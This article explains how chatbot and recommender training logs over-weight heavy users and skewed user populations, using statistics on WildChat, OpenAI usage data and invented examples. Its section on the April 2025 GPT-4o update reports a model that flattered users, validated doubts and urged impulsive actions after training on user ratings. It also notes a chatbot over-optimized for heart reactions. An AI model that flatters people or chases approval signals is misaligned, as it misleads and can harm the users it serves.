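# Heavy users and unrepresentative user populations in logged interaction data

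## How a log of interactions turns into an average over people

An interaction log is a product's record of what its users did, such as the links they clicked, the films they rated, the videos they watched, and the conversations they had with a chatbot. Each entry is called an event. Companies and researchers train recommender systems, and increasingly chatbots, on these logs. Logs are plentiful, and they record what people did with the real product, whereas paid raters only judge samples of it. Developers hope that a system trained on enough events will learn what people want.

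An average over logged events can differ from an average over people for two reasons. The first is activity skew, the unequal number of events per user. A small share of users tends to produce much of the data, so heavy users (those with many events in the period studied) influence the average more than light users do. The second is coverage skew, the difference between the people who use a product and the public, in age, language, country and wealth among other things. How much either one matters depends on the target population, meaning the people whose preferences an estimate or a trained system is meant to reflect.

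### From a click to a preference

Xiaobu, the assistant on OPPO phones, suggests a few queries when a user opens it, before they type anything. *InitGen* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model learns to write these suggestions. The model produces five at a time, and other software picks at most three to display. The log records a ranking score for each displayed suggestion and whether the user clicked on it. If the user clicked on at least one, the whole set of five enters the training data as a good outcome, and if the user clicked on none, as a bad one. Clicks are weak evidence of preference, since a user may skip a suggestion because of its position on the screen and cannot click on one that was never displayed. Shi and colleagues therefore label the set as a whole and make no claim about any single query in it.

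Chatbots provide another kind of evidence through reaction buttons. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that Meta AI users can attach to a response. They chose the heart partly because new users who gave hearts more often on their first day were more likely to be active again in their second week. From the logs they trained a reward model, which scores responses so that a chatbot can learn to produce high-scoring ones. In a live test on randomly assigned users, the chatbot with the largest weight on predicted hearts received 28% more hearts than the baseline. Its tone also became more bubbly, and when the team optimized too strongly for the heart score, the chatbot began closing with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

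Users give a heart to only about 0.1% of messages, and every response without a heart has a label of zero in the training data. A satisfied user who never gives hearts therefore looks the same in the data as a dissatisfied one.

Stored conversations can be used for training even if users never pressed a feedback button. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) took conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with two older OpenAI models, and used each user's next message as feedback on the model's previous answer. Suppose a user asks for a bare yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The method adds the complaint to the model's input and recomputes the probability of each word in the original answer. Training then makes the words that gained probability more likely in future and the words that lost it less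 likely. After this training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, won 51.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, up from 49.3%. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, under idealized assumptions about users and models, the procedure maximizes the hidden preferences of whoever is interacting. That is a reasonable goal for one conversation, but it leaves open whose preferences the model ends up with after training on a whole log.

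A follow-up message may not reveal much. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, also extracted feedback from WildChat and a similar collection. Using the content of that feedback in training helped on short, human-designed test questions, but not on longer and more complex ones. Weighting cannot fix this, because it only changes how much each piece of evidence counts.

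### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user reactions changing a chatbot comes from OpenAI, which rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

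OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the last stage of training, in which the model writes responses to prompts, several reward signals rate them, and the company updates the model toward the higher-rated ones. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company added that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

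The checks before launch relied partly on the same kind of evidence. In a small A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the user signals. It later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

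The episode shows that reactions in a log can noticeably change a model that hundreds of millions of people use. It is weaker evidence about skew, because OpenAI published no breakdown of the ratings by user. The change may have been driven by a few prolific raters or by a broad majority who like compliments, and reweighting users would help only in the first case.

### Why the sum favours heavy users

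Training adjusts a model to make a loss as small as possible, the loss being a number that measures how badly the model fits the data. In the usual set-up the loss is a sum over events. Write n for the number of events a user has in the log, and group the sum by user:

total loss = sum over events of (loss on that event) = sum over users of n × (that user's average loss)

Summing the loss over events weights each user's average loss by n, the number of events from that user, so heavy users count for more even if nobody chose to favor them. Dividing the sum by the total number of events leaves the users' relative weights unchanged. Kleine Buening and colleagues average their loss over interactions in this way. Shi and colleagues sum theirs over logged sets of suggestions, but add a weight that partly offsets the disproportionate share of feedback from highly active users.

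Engineers choose which events n counts, and this choice can matter as much as any explicit weight. In the Xiaobu data, a set of suggestions counts once whether the user saw one of them or three, but a person who opens the assistant twenty times a day can supply twenty sets. In the WildChat experiment, the event is a follow-up message. Kleine Buening and colleagues started from about 20,000 conversations and dropped around 6,000 that consisted of one prompt and one response, so someone who asked one question, got a good answer and left has an n of zero. The remaining 14,000 conversations gave about 50,000 training examples, with long conversations supplying more than short ones.

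In the simplest case, the result of training on a log is literally an average. Suppose a model has a single setting, the probability of giving a long answer, and the log records for each event whether the user preferred the long version. The setting that minimizes the usual losses (squared error or log loss) is the share of events in which users preferred long answers. Real models have many more settings, and a model that can tell users apart can in principle fit each of them separately, which makes each user's weight in the average matter much less. These weights matter most where everyone gets the same behaviour, as with a chatbot's default personality. OpenAI conceded in its first statement on the GPT-4o update that no single default can capture every preference among 500 million weekly users.

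### The covariance identity

How far can the average over events stray from the average over users? There is an exact answer, and it takes three lines of algebra. Let v be a user's preference, for instance the share of that user's events in which he or she preferred the long answer. The event average adds up n × v over all users and divides by the total number of events. Dividing top and bottom by the number of users gives

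event average = mean(n × v) / mean(n)

The covariance of n and v, which measures whether they rise and fall together across users, is by definition

Cov(n, v) = mean(n × v) − mean(n) × mean(v)

Solve this for mean(n × v), put the result into the first line, and the user average, mean(v), separates out:

event average = user average + Cov(n, v) / mean(n)

Network scientists know the same identity from the friendship paradox, the finding that your friends have on average more friends than you do. People with many friends turn up on many friend lists, so an average taken over friendships counts them many times. Lee and Jo (2026), in *Friendship paradoxes in networks*, review the generalized version, in which the average runs over some other attribute of the friends, such as happiness. If one reads "number of events" for "number of friends", their formula is the one above. They write the covariance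 as a product of three factors, which makes its behaviour easier to see:

gap = (correlation of n and v) × (spread of n) × (spread of v) / mean(n)

where the spreads are standard deviations. The gap vanishes if every user has the same number of events, or if every user has the same preference. The interesting case is the one in which users differ in both respects and the correlation is zero. Then the gap is still zero, however lopsided the log. Activity skew biases the average only if use and preference go together. (It makes the average noisier in any case, since fewer people carry most of the weight.) The sign can go either way, as Jo and Eom (2014), in *Generalized friendship paradox in networks with tunable degree-attribute correlation*, point out: a positive correlation pushes the event average above the user average, and a negative one pushes it below.

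The complaint that "a few users dominate the data" is therefore incomplete, because it also has to show that those users want something different from the rest. That can be true of one preference and false of another in the same log. Heavy users might like longer answers than light users do but have the same taste in jokes. In the Xiaobu logs, the click rate, a very crude measure of preference, generally rises with activity, so the busiest users supply more records and also more clicks per suggestion shown. This doesn't show whether they want different suggestions.

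### A hundred users

In an invented example, a chatbot has a hundred users, ten heavy and ninety light, and its log records for each event whether the user preferred a long or short answer.

| | Heavy users | Light users | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Events per user | 50 | 2 | 6.8 on average |
| Events in total | 500 | 180 | 680 |
| Share of events | 73.5% | 26.5% | 100% |
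| Prefer long answers | 80% | 40% | 44% by user, 69.4% by event |

The user average is (10 × 80% + 90 × 40%) / 100, or 44%. The event average is (500 × 80% + 180 × 40%) / 680, or 69.4%. A company that looked at its events would conclude that long answers are clearly preferred, although most of its users lean against them. The identity accounts for the whole gap. The covariance of n and v is 1.728 and the mean of n is 6.8, so the gap is 1.728 / 6.8 = 0.254, or 25.4 percentage points.

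If heavy users prefer long answers 40% of the time, like everyone else, both averages are 40%, even though heavy users still supply 73.5% of the events. If heavy users prefer long answers only 20% of the time, the event average falls to 25.3% and the user average to 38%, so the log now understates the demand for long answers.

Averaging over events in the log also overstates how much people use the product. The average user has 6.8 events, but an event picked at random comes, on average, from a user with about 37. Lee and Jo call this the inspection paradox. When larger items are more likely to be picked, the average item in the sample is larger than the average item in the population.

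Medical statisticians met the same problem in trials that assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a made-up example in which three clusters of 10 participants each have a treatment effect of 5, and three clusters of 100 each have an effect of 1. The average effect is 1.4 over participants and 3 over clusters. If we treat participants as events and clusters as users, the covariance between a user's number of events and the effect is negative. The paper's term for the condition that produces such differences is "informative cluster size".

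The choice also matters with real data. In *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, Kahan, Blette and colleagues (2024) re-analysed a published trial and got odds ratios from 1.38 (p = 0.17) to 1.83 (p = 0.03), depending on how the target effect weighted participants and whether they summarized outcomes overall or within each cluster first. At the usual 0.05 threshold, only the higher of these two odds ratios would count as statistically significant.

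Which average is right depends on the question. For a programme to reduce deaths in hospital, Kahan and colleagues recommend the average over patients, but for one to change how doctors prescribe antibiotics, the average over doctors may also be of interest. Similarly, 69.4% is the right figure for predicting what the next event will call for, and 44% is the right figure for what the average user prefers. It is a mistake to compute the average over events and report it as the average over users.

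### Correcting one skew leaves the other

Suppose the hundred users live in a town of a thousand, and the other nine hundred residents, who have never opened the chatbot, would prefer long answers 30% of the time. If the target population is the town, the correct figure is 31.4%. Giving every user the same total weight corrects for differences in activity and moves the estimate from 69.4% to 44%. Reweighting can't close the remaining gap because the log contains no events from the other nine hundred residents.

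Weighting events by age alone also fails, because it doesn't reduce the influence of heavy users. Suppose the users are younger than the town's residents, and an analyst weights the events so that each age group's share of events matches its share of residents. If every age group has the same mix of one heavy user to nine light ones, each group's event average is 69.4%, so the overall weighted average is also 69.4%, whatever the weights. The age profile now matches the town's, but the heavy tenth of users in each age group still supplies 73.5% of that group's events.

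The two skews are hard to separate among the lightest users. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, imagine a website with two hundred users, half of whom visit every day while the other half visit on any given day with a probability of 50%. A one-day log contains about 150 people, and heavy users make up two thirds of them but only half of all users. Counting each logged user once does not correct this, because about fifty light users are missing from the log. A user who visits on any day with probability p appears in a log of k days with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a longer log catches more of the light users. But the bias shrinks slowly when many people use the product very rarely. In the model that Wang and colleagues analyse, doubling the length of the experiment only halves the bias.

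There are three main views on how to weight logged interactions. Per-event weighting counts every event equally, so a user's influence grows with use. Its defenders hold that a system should serve the use people actually make of it. Per-user normalization scales each user's events to the same total weight, on the principle that people should count equally however often they return. Post-stratification weights groups of users to match their known shares of the target population, which appeals to those who think a system should reflect the public and not just its customers.

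## How much of the data heavy users produce

The choice between per-event weighting and per-user normalization matters only if some users produce more events than others. In published logs the differences are large, but their size depends heavily on what the analyst counts as a user and as an event.

### The Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient

A Lorenz curve plots the fraction of all events produced by each fraction of users, counting up from the lightest user. If everyone has the same number of events, the curve is a straight diagonal. Otherwise it sags below the diagonal. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. It is 0 when use is equal and approaches 1 when one user among many produces almost all the events. A simpler measure, the top-10% share, is the fraction of events produced by the heaviest tenth of users.

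In the invented chatbot with ten heavy and ninety light users, the top-10% share is 73.5%. The Lorenz curve is two straight lines that meet where the lightest 90% of users have supplied 26.5% of events. The Gini coefficient is the heavy group's share of events minus its share of users, or 0.735 − 0.1 = 0.635. In a real log, the same subtraction gives a minimum for the coefficient, because any inequality within the two groups adds to it.

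There is also a maximum. Everyone in a log has at least one event, so the Gini coefficient can't exceed

1 − 1 / (mean events per user)

If every user has at least one event and the mean is two, half the events are spread evenly over all users. Only the other half can come from a single person, so the Gini coefficient cannot exceed 0.5. A product that most people try once will therefore have a modest Gini coefficient even if a few people use it extremely heavily.

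### Clicks and votes

*Recommendation Scheme Based on Converging Properties for Contents Broadcasting* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2014) analysed 3,462,339 visits to ifeng.com, a Chinese news and entertainment portal, by 262,055 users, counting each SIM card as one user. The records came from China Mobile's network in Zhejiang province for the week of 19 to 25 April 2014. The log is well documented, but its age makes it mostly of historical value. The most active 10% of users made more than half of the visits and the most active 20% made nearly 70%, which implies a Gini coefficient of at least about 0.53. The top 10% averaged more than 66 visits in the week, compared with about five for the bottom 80%. Sun and colleagues wanted to reduce network traffic by sending popular pages to phones in advance, and concluded that such a system should concentrate on the most active users.

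A longer log usually shows more inequality between users, but only up to a point. Wang and colleagues describe an imaginary website with a hundred daily visitors and a hundred others who each come on about half of all days. If each visit counts as one event, everyone present in a one-day log has exactly one event, so the Gini coefficient is 0. It rises to 0.12 for two days and about 0.20 for a week, then falls back towards 0.17 as random variation in the light users' visits averages out. The users and their habits are the same throughout, so a one-week figure and a two-year figure are comparable only if they are recomputed for the same window.

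Votes on posts are a kind of rating, and it matters who the silent users are. *Characterizing the country-wide adoption and evolution of the Jodel messaging app* (Reelfs, Hohlfeld and colleagues, 2022) uses the operator's records for Saudi Arabia up to August 2017. Jodel shows anonymous posts to people nearby, who can vote them up or down. The app creates one account per device, and the records cover 1.2 million accounts and 1,155 million interactions, or roughly 960 per account. Posts and replies make up 469 million of these interactions, and most of the rest are votes. Someone who reads Jodel every evening but never posts or votes appears in the records only as a registration.

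Analysts choose whether to include accounts that never vote, and the choice changes measured concentration a good deal. If half of all accounts never vote, a Gini coefficient of 0.5 among voters becomes 0.75 among all accounts, and the top 10% of voters are the top 5% of all accounts.

Researchers who build rating datasets often delete light users instead. The public MovieLens collections of film ratings, for instance, leave out people with fewer than 20 ratings. A similar cutoff would remove all ninety light users from the invented chatbot and leave ten equally active heavy users, so the Gini coefficient would fall from 0.635 to 0. Activity skew measured on a filtered dataset therefore describes only the users who remain after filtering.

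### Conversations in WildChat

WildChat's developers collected its conversations by offering free access to OpenAI's models to people who agreed to share their data. People used the models through web apps on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, counted 2,641,054 users and 4,743,336 conversations in WildChat-4.8M. Nearly 95% of the users have a single conversation, and about 99% have fewer than ten. The roughly 5% with more than one therefore supply about 47% of all conversations.

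Karnam and colleagues needed a comparison group for 300 ChatGPT users who had donated their full histories, each with at least 100 conversations and at least 90 days of activity. Only 837 WildChat users, about one in 3,200, met both conditions. A random 300 of them had 125,495 conversations, which suggests that all 837 had about 350,000, or 7.4% of the dataset. Sampling error alone makes anything from 6% to 9% plausible.

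The table compares WildChat with the Chinese news site. The WildChat shares follow from its totals because at least 90% of its users have exactly one conversation.

| | ifeng.com visits | WildChat-4.8M conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Period | One week in April 2014 | March 2023 to July 2025 |
| A "user" is | A SIM card | A network address |
| Users | 262,055 | 2,641,054 |
| Mean events per user | 13.2 | 1.8 |
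| Top 10% share | Over 50% | 49.9% |
| Top 20% share | Nearly 70% | 55.5% |
| Gini coefficient | At least about 0.53 | 0.42 to 0.44 |

The top 10% of users account for almost the same share of activity in both logs, but the two distributions are very different. On the news site, the second-heaviest tenth of users made nearly a fifth of the visits. In WildChat, that tenth had less than 6% of the conversations, because it consists entirely of people with one conversation. WildChat's Gini coefficient is lower mainly because its users average only 1.8 conversations each, which limits the coefficient to at most 0.44. Removing everyone with a single conversation would almost certainly raise the coefficient, whereas a cut lowers it for the invented chatbot.

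Neither statistic captures how extreme WildChat's upper tail is. Karnam and colleagues report a standard deviation of 247.9 conversations per user, around a mean of 1.8. From those two numbers it follows that a conversation picked at random comes, on average, from a user with about 34,000 conversations. At least one "user" must have that many. (If such a user is among the 837 but not in the random 300, the 7.4% estimate is too low.)

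The gap between the event average and the user average grows with the standard deviation of event counts divided by their mean. In WildChat that ratio is about 138. If users split evenly on a yes-or-no preference, the standard deviation of preferences is 0.5, and a correlation of 0.001 between preference and event count would move the event average about seven percentage points away from the user average.

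Precision suffers as well. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted observations that would give the same precision as the weighted data. When each user's weight is n, the number of events, it is

(sum of n)² / (sum of n²)

If each user had one fixed preference, an average over all 4.7 million WildChat conversations would be about as precise as a simple survey of 139 people.

### When a user is a network address

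A WildChat user with 34,000 conversations is probably not one person. WildChat has no accounts, so researchers link conversations through a scrambled version of the IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. A university or company may route thousands of people through one address. In a comparison of WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) tried to remove such networks from a smaller release of the WildChat data by dropping every address that appeared with more than three countries, states or languages, or that had more than 161 conversations.

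The filter removed 3,099 addresses, or 0.17%, but these accounted for about 677,000 conversations, or 21%. The mean fell from 1.74 to 1.38 conversations per address, which lowers the highest possible Gini coefficient from 0.43 to 0.27 and the highest possible share of conversations from the top 10% of addresses from 48% to 35%. Since no remaining address has more than 161 conversations, the effective sample size is now at least 15,700. Removing this small fraction of addresses therefore changes these measures more than most differences between products would.

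It is hard to say which version is closer to the truth. The limit of 161 conversations also catches real enthusiasts, since the heavy users whom Karnam and colleagues sampled averaged 418. A person's address can also change when they switch from home broadband to a phone or when their provider reassigns addresses, so one person with forty conversations can show up as forty people with one each. Shared addresses make use look more concentrated than it is, while changing addresses make it look less concentrated, and the data don't show which error is larger. The 95% figure is best read as the share of addresses, rather than people, with a single conversation.

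Automated traffic adds to the uncertainty. Hicke and Tomlinson looked for templates, which they defined as 500-character openings shared by at least 100 conversations. Templated conversations make up 39% of the release. The most common template, with 200,698 conversations, is an instruction for a chatbot to play a character in a group chat for the online game Blockman Go. The next, with 145,547, is a request for image descriptions for the Midjourney image generator. Nine of the ten most common templates arrived in sudden bursts after September 2024, which suggests that software sent them, though some templated conversations could come from people pasting a popular prompt.

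The number of distinct addresses jumped along with the number of conversations, so some scripts apparently ran from many addresses and added many one-time users rather than a few very heavy ones. To avoid this problem, Hicke and Tomlinson restricted their main analysis to conversations before September 2024.

### What the AI companies' figures imply

Companies with user accounts can identify people far better than WildChat can. Hicke and Tomlinson had access to Bing Copilot logs from April to September 2024, which identify users by logins and cookies. The number of days on which a person was active followed a power law with a cutoff, with many light users and a long tail of heavier ones. Their sample can't show how much of the data the tail produced, because they drew about 250 users for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and about 250 more with 50 or more. The sample's average of 68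 conversations per user also results from this design, so it doesn't describe Copilot's users as a whole.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's data to study Codex, the company's tool for carrying out tasks such as writing and testing software with little supervision. The paper measures output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model generates. In the 28 days to 11 June 2026, fewer than 1% of active users on personal plans used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of the tokens that all active personal-plan users generated across Codex and ChatGPT. On business plans, 17.3% of active users used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of the tokens.

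Johnston and colleagues group people by product rather than by volume, but their figures still give a minimum share for the heaviest users, because the heaviest users produce at least as much as any other group of the same size. The heaviest 1% of personal users must account for at least 16.5% of output tokens, and the heaviest 17.3% of business users for at least 63.3%. The true shares are probably well above these minimums, since some people who don't use Codex use ChatGPT heavily, and Codex users also generate tokens in ChatGPT.

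In the same data, the event average is higher than the user average. Among engineers on business plans, the average person generated 26.8% of their tokens in Codex, but Codex produced 88.3% of all the engineers' tokens. For legal staff, the figures were 1.9% and 17.6%. *How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that inside OpenAI, Codex accounts for more than 85% of the average worker's tokens and 99.8% of the company's total.

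### Counting tokens instead of conversations

Usage looks more concentrated when measured in tokens than in conversations, because heavy users tend to have more conversations and longer ones. The effect is mild in WildChat, where the sampled heavy users averaged 2.6 turns (one prompt and its answer each) per conversation, against 1.7 for all users. When the sample is scaled up, the 837 heavy users account for 7.4% of conversations but 11.6% of turns.

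The gap between heavy and typical users is much wider for tools that work on their own. Johnston and colleagues found that on 11 June 2026 the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours. An employee at the 99th percentile had it running for about 71 hours per day, which is possible because one person can run several agents at once. In a log that records every step those agents take, that employee would have a very large weight, although they may have typed only a few instructions.

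OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that "frontier firms" produced 8.3 times as much output as "typical firms" in June 2026, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) repeats the figure. Each month, the company ranks its enterprise customers by output tokens per active user and compares the top 10% with those between the 45th and 55th percentiles. The gap ranges from 5.3 times in manufacturing to 11.7 times in information and technology.

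OpenAI's comparison is between firms rather than people, and it gives a ratio of averages rather than a share of the data. A single engineer who runs agents all day could lift a small firm into the top tenth while most colleagues barely use the product. A large, typical firm may well supply more tokens in total than a small frontier one. Much of the gap also comes from counting tokens rather than messages. In an earlier edition, OpenAI put the difference at 3.5 times and attributed only 36% of it to the number of messages. OpenAI cautions that a short answer can be very valuable and a long one may add little.

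Figures for individual employees are less complete. *The 6x Gap*, an unsigned online summary from AI Native Landscape, says a December 2025 OpenAI report found that "frontier workers" send six times as many messages as the median employee. Calculating these workers' share of all messages would require the rest of the distribution. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) broke down 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organizations by job and seniority, six months after each organization adopted ChatGPT Enterprise. Early-career employees sent, on average, 13 more messages a week than executives. A gap between group averages shows little about how much message counts vary among the individuals in each group.

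## How a product's users differ from the public

Even if everyone used a product equally often, its log would describe only the people who use it. How far an average over those people strays from the public depends on how many people are missing and how different they are. Write m for the share of the target population that never appears in the log. The population average is (1 − m) times the average over logged users plus m times the average over missing people, so

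logged average − population average = m × (logged average − missing average)

In the invented town, 90% of residents don't use the product (m = 0.9). Users prefer long answers 14 percentage points more often than non-users, so the gap between users and the town as a whole is 0.9 × 14 = 12.6 points.

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of ChatGPT users at more than 1 billion. The world has nearly 6 billion adults, so if they are the target population, m, the share who are non-users, is still about 0.8. A ten-point difference between users and non-users on some preference would put the users' average about eight points away from the population's. Usage statistics show which groups a log over- and under-represents, but not what non-users prefer.

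OpenAI publishes such statistics under the name Signals. The October edition, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), covers free and paid personal plans from July 2024 to September 2026. Its breakdowns by age and name give shares of messages, which differ from shares of users:

share of messages = share of users × (group's messages per user / overall messages per user)

A small share of messages can mean that a group has few users, or that it has many who write little.

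### Age and gender

Rijo (2026) reviewed all 24 files in the October edition for *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. The table compares the message shares he reports with rounded figures for the world's adults, which are consistent with United Nations estimates.

| | Messages, July 2024 | Messages, September 2026 | World's adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–24 | 39.3% | 30.6% | About 15% |
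| Ages 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% | About 15% |
| Typically feminine first names | 42.2% | 51.8% | About 50% women |

People aged 18 to 24 send about twice their proportional share of messages, and people aged 65 and over send about a fifth of theirs. Because the two groups are about the same size, the younger one sends roughly eleven messages for every one from the older. In July 2024 the ratio was 44 to one. The skew is milder in middle age. People aged 35 to 54 make up about a third of the world's adults, and the Slovak blogger Mikolaj, in *Ako Slováci používajú umelú inteligenciu?*, puts their share of messages in September 2026 at 28.4%.

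In the first quarter of 2026, every age group sent more messages than before and people over 35 gained share, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). The falling share of young users therefore doesn't mean that they are leaving.

Within Signals, which uses the same age band throughout, the share fell 8.7 points over 26 months. Comparison with an older figure suggests a steeper fall. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that people aged 18 to 25 sent around 46% of the messages from adults who had stated their age, about 15 points more than the 30.6% in Signals little more than a year later. But the paper's age band is a year wider, which by itself could account for around five points of the difference.

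The youth skew is stronger in India. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) reports that people aged 18 to 24 send just under half of the country's messages, and calls this broadly consistent with under-25s making up 40% of the population. The comparison is misleading because the 40% includes children, while the messages come only from adults. If Indians under 25 are spread evenly across ages, people aged 18 to 24 make up 11.2% of the population and about 16% of adults, so their share of messages is about three times their share of the adult population.

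All these age figures are self-reported. OpenAI excludes users who give no age or an age under 18, but a 16-year-old who claims to be 18 is counted as a young adult. These false ages exaggerate the youth skew, though nobody outside the company can tell by how much. Missing ages could exaggerate or understate the skew, depending on which users leave their age out.

OpenAI doesn't ask users their gender but infers it from their first names. Chatterji and colleagues found that in the first few months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, about 80% of the active users they could classify had typically masculine names. By June 2025, that share had fallen to 48%. A year later, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) again found that most classified users had typically feminine names.

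Although the overall split is nearly even, feminine names are clearly more common in Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia, and masculine names are clearly more common in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola and Mali. In India, a little over 40% of classified users have feminine names.

The method accepts a name only if more than 95% of the people who have it are of one gender. Many Sikh first names, such as Gurpreet, are common among both men and women and would fail that test. If names that OpenAI can't classify account for a fifth of all messages, women's true share could in principle be anywhere from 41% to 61%. The problem varies by country, and OpenAI omits countries where it can classify fewer than half of active users' names. This kind of error could easily explain a lead of two or three points, but it can't easily explain the move from 80% masculine names to near-parity.

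### Language

According to OpenAI, over half of ChatGPT's weekly active users in June 2026 mainly used a language other than English. Each user counts towards the language they write the most messages in. Someone who writes 60% of their messages in Hindi and 40% in English counts entirely as a Hindi user, so the share of messages in English could be higher or lower than the share of users counted as English users.

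The figure also means that English speakers could still be just under half of all users. By common estimates, fewer than one person in five worldwide speaks English, even as a second language. In that case, English speakers' share of users would be more than twice their share of the world's population.

After English, the most common languages on ChatGPT are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Mandarin has more native speakers than any other language but isn't among them, mainly because OpenAI doesn't operate in China. Hindi isn't among them either, although India is ChatGPT's largest market outside the United States. Many Indians probably write to it in English, and others in another Indian language.

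In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) compared the share of Microsoft Bing Copilot users in each country who wrote mainly in English with the share of the population able to speak it. They sampled 54,841 people who used the product between April and September 2024, taking up to 250 from each of 227 countries and territories. Everyone in the sample had at least five conversations.

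In Asia and Africa, the share of Copilot users who mainly used English tended to be larger than the share of the public who could speak it. That shouldn't happen if a country's users are a cross-section of its public, since people who don't know English are unlikely to write mainly in it. The estimates of who speaks English are noisy, but the pattern recurs across many countries. In Europe and the Americas, the share of the public who could speak English was larger. This is weak evidence against a skew, because people who know English may still prefer their own language.

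One likely cause is that the models worked badly in many languages. Daepp and Slaughter averaged the scores of 15 models on MMLU-ProX, a multilingual knowledge test. The mean was 64.6% for twelve languages of Europe and the Americas and 41.3% for five African languages. Languages with scores below about 65% were rare in the Copilot data, and even Arabic appeared less than a hundredth as often as English.

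The study is descriptive, so it can't show that poor performance kept people away. If poor performance did keep them away, the skew would tend to perpetuate itself in any system that learns from its log, because a language with few users supplies few events to learn from. Arabic still became one of ChatGPT's leading languages by 2026. Because this compares two different products, it can't show whether the difference comes from better models or a different user base.

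### Country

ChatGPT has grown fastest since July 2023 in Africa and Asia, and in countries that rank low on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, schooling and life expectancy. OpenAI plots each group's weekly users relative to the group's starting point, so the chart doesn't show how many people in each group use ChatGPT. Fast growth is also easier from a low starting point.

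Suppose one country goes from 1 user per hundred people to 6, and another from 15 to 45. Usage has grown sixfold in the first and threefold in the second, but the gap between them has widened from 14 users per hundred people to 39.

India is one of the few countries for which published figures allow an estimate of the level of ChatGPT use. Mint's *ChatGPT crosses 100 million weekly users in India* calls the country the largest market outside the United States. India had more than 1.4 billion people, so it had about 7 weekly users per hundred residents. If market size refers to weekly users, the United States had at least 100 million of them in a population of about 340 million. That is at least 29 per hundred residents, or at least four times India's rate.

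For other countries, OpenAI mostly gives ranks by messages per person. Its list of the ten fastest risers in the first quarter of 2026 includes poor countries with little use, such as Haiti, which climbed nine places to 82nd, Tanzania, which climbed six to 96th, and Papua New Guinea, which climbed five to 104th. It also includes Austria, a rich country with high use, which rose from 15th to 11th.

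In August, OpenAI cited further gains in rank, led by Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica, as evidence that the adoption gap is closing. Ranks alone can't show this, because a country near the bottom can overtake its neighbours while falling further behind the top, as in the example with 6 and 45 users per hundred. Messages per person also depend on both the number of users and how much each one writes, so a country can rise because its existing users write more.

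### Wealth

Richer countries use chatbots more, but the size of the gap depends on whether people without internet access are counted. Chatterji and colleagues divided ChatGPT's weekly users in each country by the number of people with internet access, and found that growth between May 2024 and May 2025 was disproportionately high in countries with a GDP per person between $10,000 and $40,000. This measure makes usage in poor countries look higher than it would as a share of all adults, because more of their residents are offline.

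Daepp and Slaughter cite an estimate by Liu and Wang that low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of visits to generative AI websites in March 2024. About one in twelve people live in those countries. They also cite a Microsoft report that adoption grew twice as fast in the Global North as in the Global South in the second half of 2025. This seems to contradict OpenAI's finding of faster growth in less developed countries, but the two findings cover different products and periods, and one may measure percentage points added while the other measures growth relative to a low base.

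The gap matters for training if people in poorer countries want different things from a chatbot. Daepp and Slaughter classified the Copilot conversations by purpose and found that users in poorer countries were more likely to come mainly for schoolwork, while those in richer countries were more likely to come mainly for leisure, meaning entertainment, hobbies or casual learning. The Spearman correlation with GDP per person, which compares countries' rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.64 for schoolwork and 0.69 for leisure.

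The paper offers three explanations. Students in every country may be the first to adopt chatbots, and poorer countries may be at an earlier stage of adoption. People in richer countries may use other chatbots for paid work because they can afford subscriptions. Or people's needs may differ between richer and poorer countries. If the first explanation is right, the difference should shrink as more people in poorer countries start to use chatbots, and today's users there would not be representative of later ones. If the third is right, a log with few users from poor countries will keep understating the demand for help with schoolwork.

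There is less evidence on wealth within countries. The first edition of Signals sorts messages by country, plan, age and name, among other things, but not by income or education. Chatterji and colleagues summarize surveys in the United States and Denmark that found more use of generative AI among men, young people and people with degrees. One of those surveys, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, found that 28% of American adults used ChatGPT in late 2024.

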